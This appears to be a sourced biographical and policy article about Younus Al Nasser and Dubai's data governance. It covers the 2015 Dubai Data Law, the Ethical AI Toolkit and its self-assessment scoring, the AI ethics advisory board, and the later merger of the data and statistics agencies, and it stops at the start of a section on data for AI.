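# Younus Al Nasser: his career in Dubai's data and digital government

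## Early posts and the creation of Dubai Data, to 2018

Younus Al Nasser is an Emirati official who runs the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, a Dubai government agency. The newspaper Al Bayan gave his title as chief executive in *دبي الرقمية* (2026). The agency is part of Digital Dubai, the authority responsible for the emirate's digital services. Al Nasser has led the Establishment and its predecessor since March 2016, and in 2019 and 2020 he also chaired the board that advised the city on AI ethics.

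Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates. It has its own ruler, laws and departments, separate from the federal government's laws and ministries. The Executive Council of Dubai, under the Crown Prince, oversees the emirate's departments and issues the resolutions that appoint senior officials. Some people hold office in both governments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, for example, is Ruler of Dubai and the federation's vice-president and prime minister. Both governments also hold records about the city, which complicates any attempt by Dubai to manage them.

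Al Nasser's agency was at first part of Smart Dubai, the office that ran the city's digital services until Digital Dubai absorbed it in 2021. Gulf News, in *Shaikh Mohammed amends 2016 law on Dubai Data Establishment*, vaguely described the office's task as facilitating the emirate's "smart transformation". Al Nasser gave a little more detail in a talk at a telecoms summit, which Smart Cities World Forums reported in *Our ultimate goal is to make Dubai the smartest and happiest city*. He dated Smart Dubai's launch to 2013 and put its mandate at 100 initiatives and 1,000 services. He argued that smartphones make people happier only because of what people can do with them, such as paying a bill or making an appointment, and that a city's technology likewise needs to provide a service.

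Information about his career before 2016 comes from one short paragraph that several conference organisers have printed. The UN Statistics Division's *H.E. Younus Al Nasser* and the International Telecommunication Union's *AL NASSER Younus* have the same wording, so they count as one source, and the promotional tone suggests that Smart Dubai supplied it. According to this paragraph, Al Nasser was director of projects and security systems at the Dubai Electronic Security Centre, the emirate's cyber-security agency, where he used "agile" and "lean" project management, which favour short work cycles and little waste. A 2014 law established the Centre, so he probably spent no more than about two years there. The official biographies give neither his education nor his first jobs, and no reliable source in English or Arabic appears to give them.

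According to the same paragraph, he served on the Dubai Open Data Committee. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince, formed the committee by decree in November 2014 to produce a data strategy, a roadmap and a law. The law came to public notice first. Wamda's *Dubai to draft data sharing law* (October 2015) reported that the Ruler had signed it. It is unknown how much of the drafting Al Nasser did himself.

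### How the Dubai Data Law works

The Ruler issued the law on 16 October 2015. It took effect on 27 December, the day the government published it in the Official Gazette, according to Data Protection Report's *Dubai issues open data law* (2016). Dubai's Supreme Legislation Committee provides an official English translation, *Law No. (26) of 2015 Regulating Data Dissemination and Exchange* (2015), but the Arabic text prevails if the two conflict.

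The law applies to "Dubai Data", meaning any data about the emirate held by a "data provider". It defines data broadly, as facts, instructions, observations or measurements in numbers, images or any other form. Every Dubai government body is automatically a provider. The regulator, which the law calls the "Competent Entity", can add federal bodies that have data on Dubai. It can also add private companies and individuals, including those in free zones such as the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial rules.

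Commercial lawyers noticed that last power. *Dubai's new data law* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2016) pointed out that a business might be made a data provider and have to collect, store, share or publish data. The government had not yet released the criteria for choosing such businesses.

Article 7 sorts Dubai Data into two classes:

- Open data may go to anyone, either without restrictions or with the minimum restrictions that the regulator prescribes.
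- Shared data may pass only between data providers, on conditions that the regulator sets.

There is no third class for records that a department must keep entirely to itself, but other articles protect confidential material. Providers may not breach confidentiality or intellectual property rights when they publish or exchange data, and they must safeguard customer data that other legislation protects. The regulator must also adopt a policy on confidential data about individuals and companies.

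In outline, a Dubai government department first classifies its own data under the Dubai Data Manual, a rulebook that the regulator adopts in coordination with the Electronic Security Centre. The regulator then decides whether to approve the classification. The department also draws up a plan, with dated phases, for publishing its open data and exchanging its shared data, which the regulator must approve too. The department then adapts its systems, connects them to a central electronic platform and supplies the data in machine-readable form. It must keep the data up to date and report any obstacles. The manual remains in use, and the agency released an updated edition in mid-2026, as Emarat Al Youm reported in *إطلاق النسخة المطورة من «دليل بيانات دبي»* (2026).

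The regulator can designate "primary registers", each containing one consistent type of data, and put a body in charge of each. Anyone providing services must then treat the register as the sole trusted source. The aim is to stop departments from keeping duplicate records that contradict one another.

The regulator also enforces the law. According to *An Update on the Dubai Data Law*, by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, it audits providers' operational and technical compliance and investigates complaints. Its head can give employees the status of law enforcement officers, who may write violation reports and call in the police if necessary. The law itself sets no fines, and Article 16 leaves penalties to a separate resolution by the Chairman of the Executive Council.

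None of the law's twenty-one articles entitles a resident to demand a dataset, so it is not a freedom-of-information law. The classification and the release plan determine what is published. Article 15 makes Dubai Data a government-owned asset and allows its use only for its intended purposes. Read literally, the article would cover a private company's records about Dubai once the regulator had named the company a provider, which helps explain the lawyers' interest in the missing criteria. The federal government has its own guide, *A Guide to Access Government Information*, but presents it to the individual emirates as a resource for setting their own procedures.

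Al Nasser views the law more favourably. In *الإحصاء.. ذاكرة المدينة وبوصلة مستقبلها*, an opinion article about official statistics published in Al Bayan in October 2026, he called it more than a regulatory framework and described it as a basis for trust in the data system. He also said Dubai was among the first cities to legislate requirements for sharing and publishing data.

### The Establishment and its first years

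Article 5 of the law left the choice of regulator to later legislation from the Ruler. In the meantime, Al Nasser's Open Data Committee, which had prepared the law, exercised the regulator's powers.

A permanent body followed in March 2016, when the Ruler issued Law No. 2 of 2016, creating the Dubai Data Establishment as a subsidiary of the Smart Dubai office (Emirates 24/7, *Mohammed visits Art Dubai*, 2016). It was to work with the Electronic Security Centre to regulate and coordinate data exchange between government bodies, and it could form partnerships with public and private organisations to fund its programmes. Sheikh Hamdan approved Executive Council Resolution No. 12 of 2016, which named the agency's chief executive.

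The announcement names the new chief executive as Younis Abdul Aziz Al Haj Mahmoud Al Ali, which is almost certainly Al Nasser with the wrong surname. The other names match those in the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues Resolutions on appointments and promotions*, which reports his later appointment to the present Establishment and calls him Younus Abdulaziz Al-Haj Mahmoud Al Nasser. He has also written about receiving the 2016 appointment. The announcement gives his existing post at Smart Dubai as deputy director general, while Al Nasser and his biographies give it as "assistant director general".

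Al Nasser (2020) gave the fullest account of how Dubai Data began in *No task is impossible for Dubai's can-do spirit*, a column for the newspaper Khaleej Times. He recalled that the task was to set up, from scratch, an entity to launch and oversee a data programme for the whole city. Few local specialists worked in data, and he wrote that this was a harder problem than the novelty of the field. He began with a core team of only a handful of people. He came to see the shortage as an advantage, and credited the programme's success to the team's systematic operations and "entrepreneurial energy". By October 2020 he was describing a Dubai Data team that spanned more than 50 government entities.

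The column thanks staff as much as it recounts history, and a tiny founding team suits its theme of large results from few people, but the detail is specific and fits the design of the law. Five or so people could not have gone through an entire government's records. The law made the departments responsible for sorting and publishing them, so the Establishment needed people inside each department.

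An undated article in EC-MEA, a trade publication, described how the Establishment welcomed 150 of these "data champions" from 22 government entities at the start of a new phase of opening and sharing city data. The article gives little detail on what the champions did next. Given the duties that the law places on departments, their work presumably included classifying their employers' data and preparing it for release. If the 22 entities in this article and the "more than 50" in the 2020 column are counts of the same thing, the network had more than doubled by 2020.

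Al Nasser said on that occasion that open data on the Dubai Data Portal would let entrepreneurs, data scientists and government departments look for patterns and design new services. Shared data, he said, would make the government more efficient, because departments could draw on secure central registries of the most valuable records. Residents would therefore benefit from shared data indirectly, through quicker services, without seeing the data.

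Detailed policies came next. The Dubai Data Policies of 2017 had their public launch at a press conference on 5 February 2018, which Zawya covered in *Smart Dubai launches Dubai Data Policies in collaboration with Supreme Legislation Committee* (2018). The organisers presented them as the second most important pillar of the data initiative after the law. They had reason to, since the law is full of obligations to act "in accordance with" policies that it does not contain. Article 6 told the regulator to approve policies on five subjects:

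- the protection of confidential data
- intellectual property in data
- classification, publication and exchange
- use and reuse
- technical standards for the central platform

This launch came more than two years after the law took effect. Departments may have worked from the policies before the press conference, but the government presented them to the public, including outside companies and researchers, in February 2018.

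Later that year Dubai hosted the UN World Data Forum, a meeting of statisticians, officials and data specialists. Al Nasser was listed as a speaker, but the UN Statistics Division biography, which comes from that event, does not give the topic of his contribution. MBRF's *Younus Al Nasser*, a speaker page from the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation, lists him for a session in December 2018 at the Knowledge Summit, a separate conference in Dubai. The 70-minute session was on information and data as a cornerstone of the knowledge economy. The page's biography still describes him as guiding the effort to make Dubai the world's smartest city "by 2017", a date that had already passed.

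It also calls the Dubai Data Initiative "the most ambitious data initiative globally". Similar claims recur for years. Al Nasser told EC-MEA that the Ruler had launched the world's "most ambitious and comprehensive" data initiative, and in 2020 he wrote that no single government entity had ever been given the job of building, opening and sharing a whole data ecosystem. The agency makes the claim for itself in Digital Dubai's *About Dubai Data & Statistics*.

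All of these statements come from Al Nasser or the agency he leads, except the conference biographies, which seem to repeat the agency's text. None of them includes the number of datasets Dubai had released, the share of government data that was open, or a comparison with another city. Digital Dubai gives examples of how data was used, including a dashboard that helps food inspectors plan their visits and a map of electricity and water consumption by community. These examples show that departments used some data, but not how much data the public received.

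Early outside commentary was more modest. Data Protection Report called the law one of the first open data initiatives in the Middle East. The agency has a better case on the law's breadth, because it applies to federal bodies and private companies as well as the city's own departments, and covers data exchange within government as well as publication. But these are legal powers, and showing whether Dubai used them to release an unusual amount of data would take figures from outside the agency.

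## AI ethics guidelines and the board he chaired, 2019 to 2020

In January 2019 Smart Dubai published the Ethical AI Toolkit, its voluntary guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and Al Nasser often spoke for it in public over the next two years. The toolkit consists of broad principles, more detailed guidelines and a self-assessment tool that developers use to score their own systems. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* lists the toolkit's intended users as government bodies that buy or build AI, companies that supply it, and individuals interested in how the city uses it.

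At the launch, Smart Dubai (2019) said that each company was dealing with ethical problems in its own way, and that some might hold back research because they did not know what the government would later allow. The office compared existing approaches and consulted government bodies, including the Roads and Transport Authority and the Electronic Security Centre, where Al Nasser had worked. It also consulted companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google. The announcement mentions no consumer groups or residents at this stage, though Smart Dubai invited criticism from the wider "AI community" afterwards.

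Yiwei Song gives the fullest description of the toolkit in *Dubai, United Arab Emirates* (2024), a case study for a United Nations smart-cities initiative. Song worked for Digital Dubai and lists Al Nasser among the people consulted, so this is an inside account. The case study credits the toolkit to Smart Dubai's AI Lab, set up with IBM in 2017 to develop uses of AI for the city. A UAE Government document instead credits the Dubai Data Establishment, the agency Al Nasser ran.

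### The principles and what the guidelines leave out

The principles fall into four groups:

- Ethics: AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent and as explainable as the technology permits.
- Security: they should be safe and under human control, and should be unable to harm or deceive people on their own.
- Humanity: they should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for more capable systems.
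- Inclusiveness: governance should be global, everyone should share the benefits, and AI should respect dignity, freedom and privacy.

The security and humanity groups come closest to what researchers call AI safety. As Song quotes them, systems will be "safe, secure, and controllable by humans" and should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". One principle calls for a plan for "a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent", but does not specify who should write it or what it should contain.

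The guidelines didn't fill that gap, because they expanded only on the ethics principles. They gave developers practical advice on biased data and on explaining decisions, but the toolkit had no matching guidelines for the principles on human control and deception. The self-assessment scored only fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, so a high score was not evidence that a system met the security principles.

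### How a developer scores a system

In Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, the developer or the organisation operating the system first describes the system and classifies its decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. The classification determines which guidelines apply. For each guideline, the user chooses a performance level, ticks any mitigating measures taken and answers some questions. The results page shows a percentage and any important gaps.

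The UAE AI Office's national guidelines, *AI Ethics* (2022), drew on Dubai's. They define a significant decision as one that could greatly affect a person's circumstances, such as making an employee redundant, or that affects society when a system makes many such decisions. A critical decision has especially high stakes, such as a criminal verdict that carries a life sentence.

One of the examples is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. It trains the system on records of its existing employees, most of whom share an ethnic background, and the system learns to filter applicants by name and nationality. Under the relevant guideline, developers should explore or test their data for prejudicial tendencies. The company could then balance the training data or use only the fields that matter for the job.

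Suppose the company has tested for bias by nationality but not by name, and marks itself "partial" on this guideline. According to Smart Dubai's scoring notes, "full" earns 1 point, "partial" 0.7 and "none" 0. The tool multiplies the points by a weight, which is higher for guidelines phrased as "should" than for those phrased as "should consider". The notes don't give the weights, so this example uses 2 and 1. The testing guideline is a "should", so the company earns 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 out of a possible 2.

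If the only other guideline that applied was a "should consider" that the company had fully met, it would earn 1 out of 1, and the total would be 2.4 out of 3, or 80%. Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% "decent" and one from 50% to 70% "moderate". Below 50%, it advises more work before the project goes ahead. If the company had done no testing, its total would have been 1 out of 3, or 33%, and the results page would have shown the missed guideline in red.

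Partial compliance earns a generous score. Whatever the weights, a developer who marks every applicable guideline "partial" gets exactly 70%, and changing a single answer to "full" moves the system into the "decent" band. But "not applicable" earns zero, the same as "none", so the formula, read literally, lowers a developer's score when a guideline doesn't fit the system.

More seriously, the score depends entirely on the developer's opinion. The formula does not include the ticked measures or the written answers. Smart Dubai recommended the guidelines without requiring them, and said it would not audit, check or regulate the results. It also warned that a score of 100% means only that a system meets the minimum set of guidelines for its type of decision, not that it is fully ethical.

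### Who used the tool

By February 2020 government bodies had applied the tool to 18 uses of AI, according to Smart Dubai (2020). The Roads and Transport Authority accounted for 15 of them. It was the first government body to adopt the toolkit, and it made the toolkit mandatory for all its AI systems. The AI Lab had assessed the other three, which it developed with other agencies:

- a system for the Dubai Health Authority that detects when emergency-room patients are deteriorating
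- a school finder for the Knowledge and Human Development Authority, Dubai's education regulator
- a system for Dubai Customs that rates the risk of customs declarations

The best evidence that the exercise did some good comes from the roads authority, where the tool reportedly helped identify previously unnoticed ethical gaps. The announcement doesn't describe the gaps or mention whether the authority fixed them. Smart Dubai also reported 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages since the launch, or about 44 a day, but visits don't show whether anyone applied the guidelines. None of the 18 cases came from a private company, though companies were among the intended users.

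The electricity and water authority, DEWA, followed later in 2020. It had assessed 13 uses of AI, with an average score of 89.95%, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*. Al Nasser praised the authority's progress and encouraged other public and private organisations to test their systems.

The average is less precise than it seems. DEWA could have reached it by fully meeting about two-thirds of the weighted guidelines and partly meeting the rest, or by fully meeting 90% and ignoring the other 10%. The 13 systems also differ greatly in how they could affect people. They include a gas-turbine controller, solar forecasting, a customer chatbot and a system for detecting tampering. Fairness matters much more for the tampering system, which could wrongly implicate a customer, than for the turbine controller,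 but the published average does not show how the tampering system scored.

Scores like these can still help a team find its weak points or see whether a system has improved since the last assessment. DEWA, for example, set a minimum score below which it would inspect a project more closely. But the scores can't show that a system treats people fairly, and they are a poor basis for comparing organisations, because a strict team will mark itself lower than a lenient one for the same work.

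### The AI Ethics Advisory Board

Smart Dubai set up a board to review the guidelines and advise on their future. It first met in March 2019 with Al Nasser in the chair. Smart Dubai (2019) listed 12 members, including him:

| Sector | Members' organisations |
|---|---|
| Dubai government | Smart Dubai (three members, including Al Nasser), DEWA, Dubai Police, Dubai Electronic Security Centre |
| Academic | Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government |
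| International | An expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy |
| Private | IBM, Microsoft, Google and the law firm Eversheds Sutherland |

The board's job was to explore how AI ethics could work in practice and give strategic advice on moving from "soft regulation" to trustworthy innovation. Al Nasser described its output as assistance, guidance and recommendations. The announcement gave the board no power to block a project or make an agency use the toolkit, and Song writes that compliance was decentralised by design.

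The board included people who knew the technology, but most of them had a stake in the outcome. IBM, Microsoft and Google sell AI systems, while DEWA and the police use them. Al Nasser chaired the board, which advised on guidance from his own office. No member of the original board represented consumers, though a later list in TechRadar's *Smart Dubai identifies 40 use cases from 10 different sectors* includes the consumer-protection arm of Dubai's economic department.

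The board heard the first figures on the tool's use at a meeting in early 2020. It met again on 13 August that year, according to a press release carried by Zawya (2020). Members discussed 18 proposals from consultancies, AI companies and university start-ups for new tools to detect bias, protect privacy and explain algorithms. The accounting firm PwC presented on auditing AI, and the Electronic Security Centre's member described the cyber-security and ethical issues in Dubai's pandemic contact tracing.

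The board also met at least once after 2020. According to Digital Dubai's *An Update on Our Next Steps Towards Safe and Fair AI*, a 2021 meeting started a training programme for officials and others who make decisions about AI. In the same post, Digital Dubai announced plans for three trials of AI "assurance", meaning methods that give outsiders reliable information about how a system performs, and wrote that this would go further than the existing toolkit. Unlike self-assessment, assurance gives people other than the developer reason to trust the result.

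### Al Nasser's case for voluntary guidance

Al Nasser publicly defended the toolkit mainly as a way to promote consistency. At the launch he described it as "unified guidance" that might eventually lead to common policies in Dubai and abroad. In February 2020 he said it was meant to "create consistency and avoid having every entity set its own rules". His agency was already applying the same idea to government records under the Dubai Data Law. He hoped the guidelines would eventually become a "blueprint for governments to draft pragmatic AI laws and regulations".

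In the TechRadar interview, apparently from 2020, he said it was too early to regulate AI and better to develop the technology first. He expected regulation to come as organisations put more AI into use, perhaps after four or five years. This was also the office's position. Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, Smart Dubai's director general, had said at the launch that the field was not mature enough for fixed rules and that restrictions could stifle innovation.

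One reasonable argument for waiting is that a law written around early systems might fit later ones badly. But waiting also means agencies adopt systems before anyone has to check them, and some of Dubai's early projects concerned emergency patients and customs inspections. The roads authority made the toolkit mandatory, which suggests that binding requirements were already workable, at least within a single agency.

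Al Nasser told TechRadar that good AI depends on large amounts of public and private data, and that he wanted companies to feel more confident about exchanging data and building AI. He said the city's Dubai Pulse platform held 530 datasets at the time, more than 200 of them open.

In *Dubai's unique approach to AI*, a 2019 interview with Express Computer, Al Nasser said the guidance would improve through a "positive feedback loop", in which data from the self-assessments would help the people who build and use AI. Smart Dubai tried to put this into practice the next year by requesting new tools to reduce the "red flags" that assessments raised (Smart Dubai, 2020). If a self-assessment showed that developers needed to explain a system better to consumers, for example, the office wanted to give them a way to do so. The request drew the 18 proposals that the board discussed in August.

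The loop works only if developers report their failures honestly, since a team that gives itself full marks raises no red flags. Al Nasser told Express Computer that the criteria, taken together, "assure an ethical approach", but the tool's scoring notes are more cautious, stating that even a perfect score does not make a system fully ethical. The phrase may not have been his own. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an unsigned Cities Today article, has the same wording, which suggests that both drew on text from Smart Dubai.

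In the same interview, Al Nasser said Smart Dubai was heading the data committee of the UAE's AI council, which oversees the national AI strategy. The office had used its experience of writing Dubai's data rules to help unify how the country classifies data, and was advising the council on national ethics guidelines. He did not say that he chaired the committee himself.

### Were the principles too broad?

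Some critics of ethical AI guidelines argued that they were too broad to mean anything, and that governments should drop them and teach public servants to use good judgement alongside AI. Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, addressed this objection in an article for the government-policy site Apolitical in early 2019. He wrote that the office did "not necessarily disagree", and wondered whether it would still be concentrating on the toolkit in three years, since other policy instruments might work better.

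Collinge defended the toolkit by arguing that publishing it signalled that ethics mattered if people were to accept AI, and that government and companies would have to work together on it. He also argued that cities could learn faster than remote national or international bodies because they were close to where people were developing and using the systems.

The objection is strongest against the principles that had no guidelines. An engineer can't work out what to do from an instruction to give AI "human values" or a call for a plan for more intelligent machines. The objection is weaker against a guideline such as testing data for prejudice, which a team can carry out and a colleague can check. Collinge's point about signalling is fair, but a signal doesn't require a percentage score, and the agencies went on to publicise the scores.

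The toolkit became a model for further guidance. According to Song, the UAE AI Office produced its 2022 guidelines with Dubai's AI Lab and with reference to Dubai's text. The new guidelines expanded the detailed guidance to eight principles, including safety and security, human-centred design and privacy, which Dubai's guidelines had not covered separately. The guidelines also recommended external audits of systems that make critical decisions, but they were still non-binding. The Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* repeated Dubai's statement that nobody would audit or check the results.

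The laws Al Nasser expected were slower to arrive. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, found no specific AI law in the UAE and cited Smart Dubai's guidelines as an example of the available guidance. Dubai introduced an AI policy for government entities in 2025, about five years after he predicted that regulation might come.

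## From Smart Dubai to Digital Dubai, 2020 to 2025

Between 2020 and 2023 the Ruler of Dubai amended the law on Al Nasser's agency, placed the agency in a new authority and merged it with the emirate's statistics office. Al Nasser remained chief executive throughout. The merger changed his work the most, because it added the emirate's economic and population figures to his responsibilities. Before that, he had mainly regulated data held by other departments.

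### The 2020 amendment

Law No. 2 of 2020 amended the 2016 law that created the Dubai Data Establishment. It put the agency under the general supervision of Smart Dubai's director general, according to Dubai Media's *Mohammed bin Rashid amends Law on the Establishment of Dubai Data Establishment*. The director general could approve the agency's policy, plans, structure, draft budget, accounts and projects. The chief executive and staff ran its operations and followed up on the director general's resolutions.

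The chairman of the Executive Council, not the director general, appointed the chief executive by resolution, as he had in 2016.

These rules may have made little difference to Al Nasser, because he was also an assistant director general of Smart Dubai and so presumably answered to the same person in both jobs. The announcement does not compare the new articles with the old ones, so it is hard to judge how independent the agency was before.

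Under the Dubai Data Law, the agency approved how every Dubai government body, including Smart Dubai, classified and released its data. The agency therefore reported to the head of an organisation it regulated, an obvious weakness that remained after the agency moved into Digital Dubai the next year.

### The Dubai Digital Authority

The Ruler established the Dubai Digital Authority in June 2021, according to Digital Dubai's entry on the emirate's official portal. The Supreme Legislation Committee's *Law No. (9) of 2022 Regulating the Provision of Digital Services* (2022) cites the founding law as Law No. 1 of 2021. The Ruler appointed Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori as director general in a separate decree.

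Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority* lists five bodies that came under the authority:

- the Smart Dubai Department
- Smart Dubai Government, which provided digital services and systems
- the Dubai Data Establishment
- the Dubai Electronic Security Center
- the Dubai Statistics Center

Other official descriptions list only four, leaving out the Smart Dubai Department. The department was probably the parent office, which the new authority replaced.

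The authority became the official body for information technology, data, digital transformation and information security. Its job was to write policies and strategies for the whole sector and help departments automate their work. The Ruler also gave it an economic purpose. He valued Dubai's digital economy at AED 100 billion and said he wanted to double the digital sector's contribution within two years.

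The law gave Al Nasser a new superior and a closer connection with the Statistics Center, but it did not yet put him in charge of statistics. Zawya's *Dubai Digital Authority lays foundations for the emirate's future*, a 2021 press release, quotes the heads of the four remaining bodies separately. Al Nasser, quoted as chief executive of the Dubai Data Establishment, expected its projects to "expand significantly". Arif Obaid Al Muhairi, executive director of the Statistics Center, said the Center would work closely with the authority's other entities to "re-invent the statistics sector", but neither he nor Al Nasser mentioned a merger.

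### When data and statistics merged

The Statistics Center still operated under its own name throughout 2022. It ran that year's labour force survey, and ME News' *Dubai Labor Force Survey 2022 kicks off* quotes the center's deputy executive director, Tariq Al Janahi. In December, its figures showed that the emirate's economy had grown 4.6% in the first nine months of the year (Virgin Radio Dubai, *Dubai economy grows 4.6% in first 9 months of 2022*).

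On 22 June 2023 the Dubai Media Office announced Al Nasser's appointment as chief executive of the merged agency, the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment. In his article for Al Bayan, Al Nasser dates the agency's creation to 2023.

The legal basis seems to be Law No. 24 of 2023, but the evidence for the number is weak. The number comes from a business directory (Gludo's *Digital Dubai*) and an AI-generated summary (GCC LexAI's *Law No. 24 of 2023 on Dubai Data and Digital Authority*).

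If the law was No. 24, it probably came several months after the appointment. The government announced Law No. 21 on 12 November 2023 (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on 'Dubai Taxi Company'*, 2023) and Law No. 25 on 11 December (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law forming Dubai Investment Fund*, 2023). Law No. 24 would fall between them if the Ruler issued the laws in numerical order and the announcements followed promptly.

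The government may have settled the new structure and its leaders first and passed the legislation afterwards. Two details support this. The June announcement already called Smart Dubai Government, another part of the authority, by its new name, the Digital Dubai Government Establishment. The authority also received a new law, which the Emirate of Dubai's *Decree No. 13 of 2024 Establishing the Unified Digital Window* (2024) cites as Law No. 22 of 2023. Its number suggests that it was issued at about the same time as the merged agency's law.

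The merger therefore dates from 2023, two years after the authority was created. It took effect in practice between December 2022 and June 2023, and the law probably followed near the end of 2023.

### The 2023 appointments

Sheikh Hamdan appointed Al Nasser as part of a wider change of management. Executive Council Resolutions No. 59 to 66 appointed five officials and promoted three others. Yousuf Al Shaibani became chief executive of the Electronic Security Center, which he already led as director general. Matar Al Hemeiri became chief executive of the Digital Dubai Government Establishment.

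The head of the data agency, not the head of the Statistics Center, thus took over the combined body. Al Muhairi was not among the eight. Al Janahi, the Center's deputy head in 2022, moved to the authority's central administration as executive director of "corporate enablement". Within the merged agency, Afaf BuOsaiba was promoted to executive director of data and statistics operations, a job that covered both halves of the organisation.

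The announcement gives no reasons for these choices. Al Nasser later argued for the merger on the grounds that statisticians should make more use of records the government already holds, and putting a data official in charge fits that argument.

### What the merger added to his job

A 2015 law made the Statistics Center the only official reference for statistics on Dubai, according to Gulf News' *Mohammad issues new law on Dubai Statistics Centre*. The center collected and analysed data, published reports and regulated surveys by others. Its work also included periodic population censuses and population, economic and social indicators, according to Dubai Pulse's *Dubai Statistics Center*.

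Al Nasser's agency now does this work. For its 2025 Economic Survey, for example, the agency asked a sample of private businesses for financial data through an online form and field visits. The survey covered sectors from agriculture to finance, as well as all the free zones, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment Launches Economic Survey Covering Key Sectors*.

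The results of the Dubai Economic Survey go into the national accounts, which statisticians use to calculate gross domestic product, or GDP (Zawya's *Digital Dubai emphasizes the importance of participating in the Dubai Economic Survey*). A business's contribution to GDP is roughly the value of what it produces minus the cost of the goods and services it uses up in production. Statisticians estimate this for each sector and add up the totals. If too few businesses reply, or their figures are wrong, the GDP estimate is less accurate, which helps explain why Al Nasser publicly urged companies to take part.

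The agency also took over household surveys. For its 2026 Labour Force Survey, it asked 5,000 citizen and resident families about employment, unemployment, job seeking and skills (Emirates 24|7, *Dubai launches 2026 Labour Force Survey*, 2026). Other government bodies can request surveys by writing to Digital Dubai's director general or the agency's chief executive (Digital Dubai service page, *Statistical Field Surveys*).

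The job also includes price statistics. A consumer price index tracks the cost of goods and services households buy, and its rate of increase is the usual measure of inflation. In Al Bayan, Al Nasser listed consumer prices, inflation, consumption and population among the figures the agency could improve by combining sources.

He argued there that the merger gave the agency a chance to rethink its statistical methods and supplement them with the city's own data. This is plausible because the Statistics Center knew how to design surveys, and the Dubai Data Establishment had spent seven years getting departments to organise and share their records. An up-to-date register of business licences, for instance, could help statisticians choose a representative sample of companies. The agency has since begun to apply the same idea to counting the population.

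Al Nasser's article gives no before-and-after figures, such as how much sooner the agency now publishes its price index or how many survey questions it has dropped. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much the merger has improved the statistics.

The merger also gave one agency a lot of control over Dubai's data. The agency describes itself as the only official body with a mandate to collect and publish data and statistics in Dubai. Under the 2015 law, individuals and private organisations needed the Statistics Center's permission to run a survey. If the merged agency inherited that power, a researcher would need its permission to run an independent survey to check the unemployment rate it publishes.

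Confidentiality also matters more now that businesses give their financial data to the same agency that manages the exchange of data between government departments. Companies have to trust that their answers will stay with the statisticians. Al Nasser promised "strict adherence to confidentiality and privacy requirements" when he launched the 2025 survey.

### The Data and Statistics Committee

In 2025 Al Nasser gained a role in supervising how the rest of the government handles data. Executive Council Resolution No. 13 of 2025 created the Data and Statistics Committee, with Digital Dubai's director general as chairman and Al Nasser as vice chairman. The committee replaced the Statistical Coordination Committee, which dated from 2008, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues Resolution to form Data and Statistics Committee*.

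The resolution names nine other members: Arif Abdulrahman Ahli, Khalid Ahmed Al Falasi, Khalid Ali Al Jallaf, Mohammed Yousef Al Mudharreb, Mariam Obaid Al Muhairi, Rashid Obaid Al Sharid, Omar Khalifa Al Suwaidi, Essa Harib Bin Hadher and Majida Ali Rashid. The State Security Department and the Electronic Security Center also send representatives.

The official announcement does not give the nine members' employers. Middle East AI News' *Dubai forms new government data & statistics committee*, an AI-assisted article, places Ahli in the Department of Finance and Al Mudharreb at the Roads and Transport Authority. It does not identify any member as representing a company, a university or the public.

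Some of the committee's tasks are advisory. It recommends methods for calculating statistics and gives its views on the direction of major projects. Others carry more authority:

- defining how government bodies exchange and use data
- making sure they follow the standards set by Al Nasser's agency
- overseeing compliance with the government's Data Maturity Framework, which concerns how well they manage data
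- setting up a system for organising and updating records
- identifying the data that AI applications need

All government bodies must give the committee the information and documents it requests, on time. This puts it in a considerably stronger position than the AI Ethics Advisory Board that Al Nasser had chaired, which could only offer guidance. But the announcement does not mention penalties, and it leaves the decisions needed to enforce the resolution to the chairman.

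Al Nasser's agency writes the standards and provides administrative and technical support to the committee that checks whether departments comply. Its chief executive is also the committee's vice chairman. This should help the agency deal with departments that are slow to share data, but a department that thinks a standard is unworkable would have to complain to a committee that relies on the agency that wrote the standard.

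### His titles

For most of his time at Smart Dubai, Al Nasser was both an assistant director general of the office and chief executive of its data agency. He still signed his Khaleej Times column with both titles in October 2020.

He probably never held the title of assistant director general at Digital Dubai. The 2021 press release calls him only chief executive of the Dubai Data Establishment, and the 2023 resolutions give him no additional post at the authority. The simplest explanation is that the title disappeared along with the Smart Dubai Department.

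Later sources use different titles for the same job. The Dubai Media Office called him "CEO" in September 2024, when his agency's parent authority signed an agreement with the electricity and water authority. Two months later, Zawya's *Digital Dubai to host the Dubai Data and Statistics Partners Forum* (2024) used "Chief Executive".

| Date | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Assistant director general, Smart Dubai (implied); newly appointed chief executive, Dubai Data Establishment | Al Nasser |
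| March 2017 | Both titles | ITU |
| 2018 | Both titles | UN Statistics Division |
| October 2020 | Both titles | Al Nasser |
| 2021 | Chief executive, Dubai Data Establishment | Zawya |
| June 2023 | Chief executive, Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment | Dubai Media Office |
| November 2024 | Same post | Zawya |
| 2025 | Also vice chairman, Data and Statistics Committee | Dubai Media Office |
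| July 2026 | Chief executive, Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment | Al Bayan |

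## Data for AI and official statistics, 2024 to 2026

Since the 2023 merger, Al Nasser's agency has had two large projects. One is to make government data usable by AI systems, and the other is to replace the traditional population census with a count from official records. Both rely on departments sharing accurate data, which the agency has been trying to arrange since 2016.

### The data platform and synthetic records

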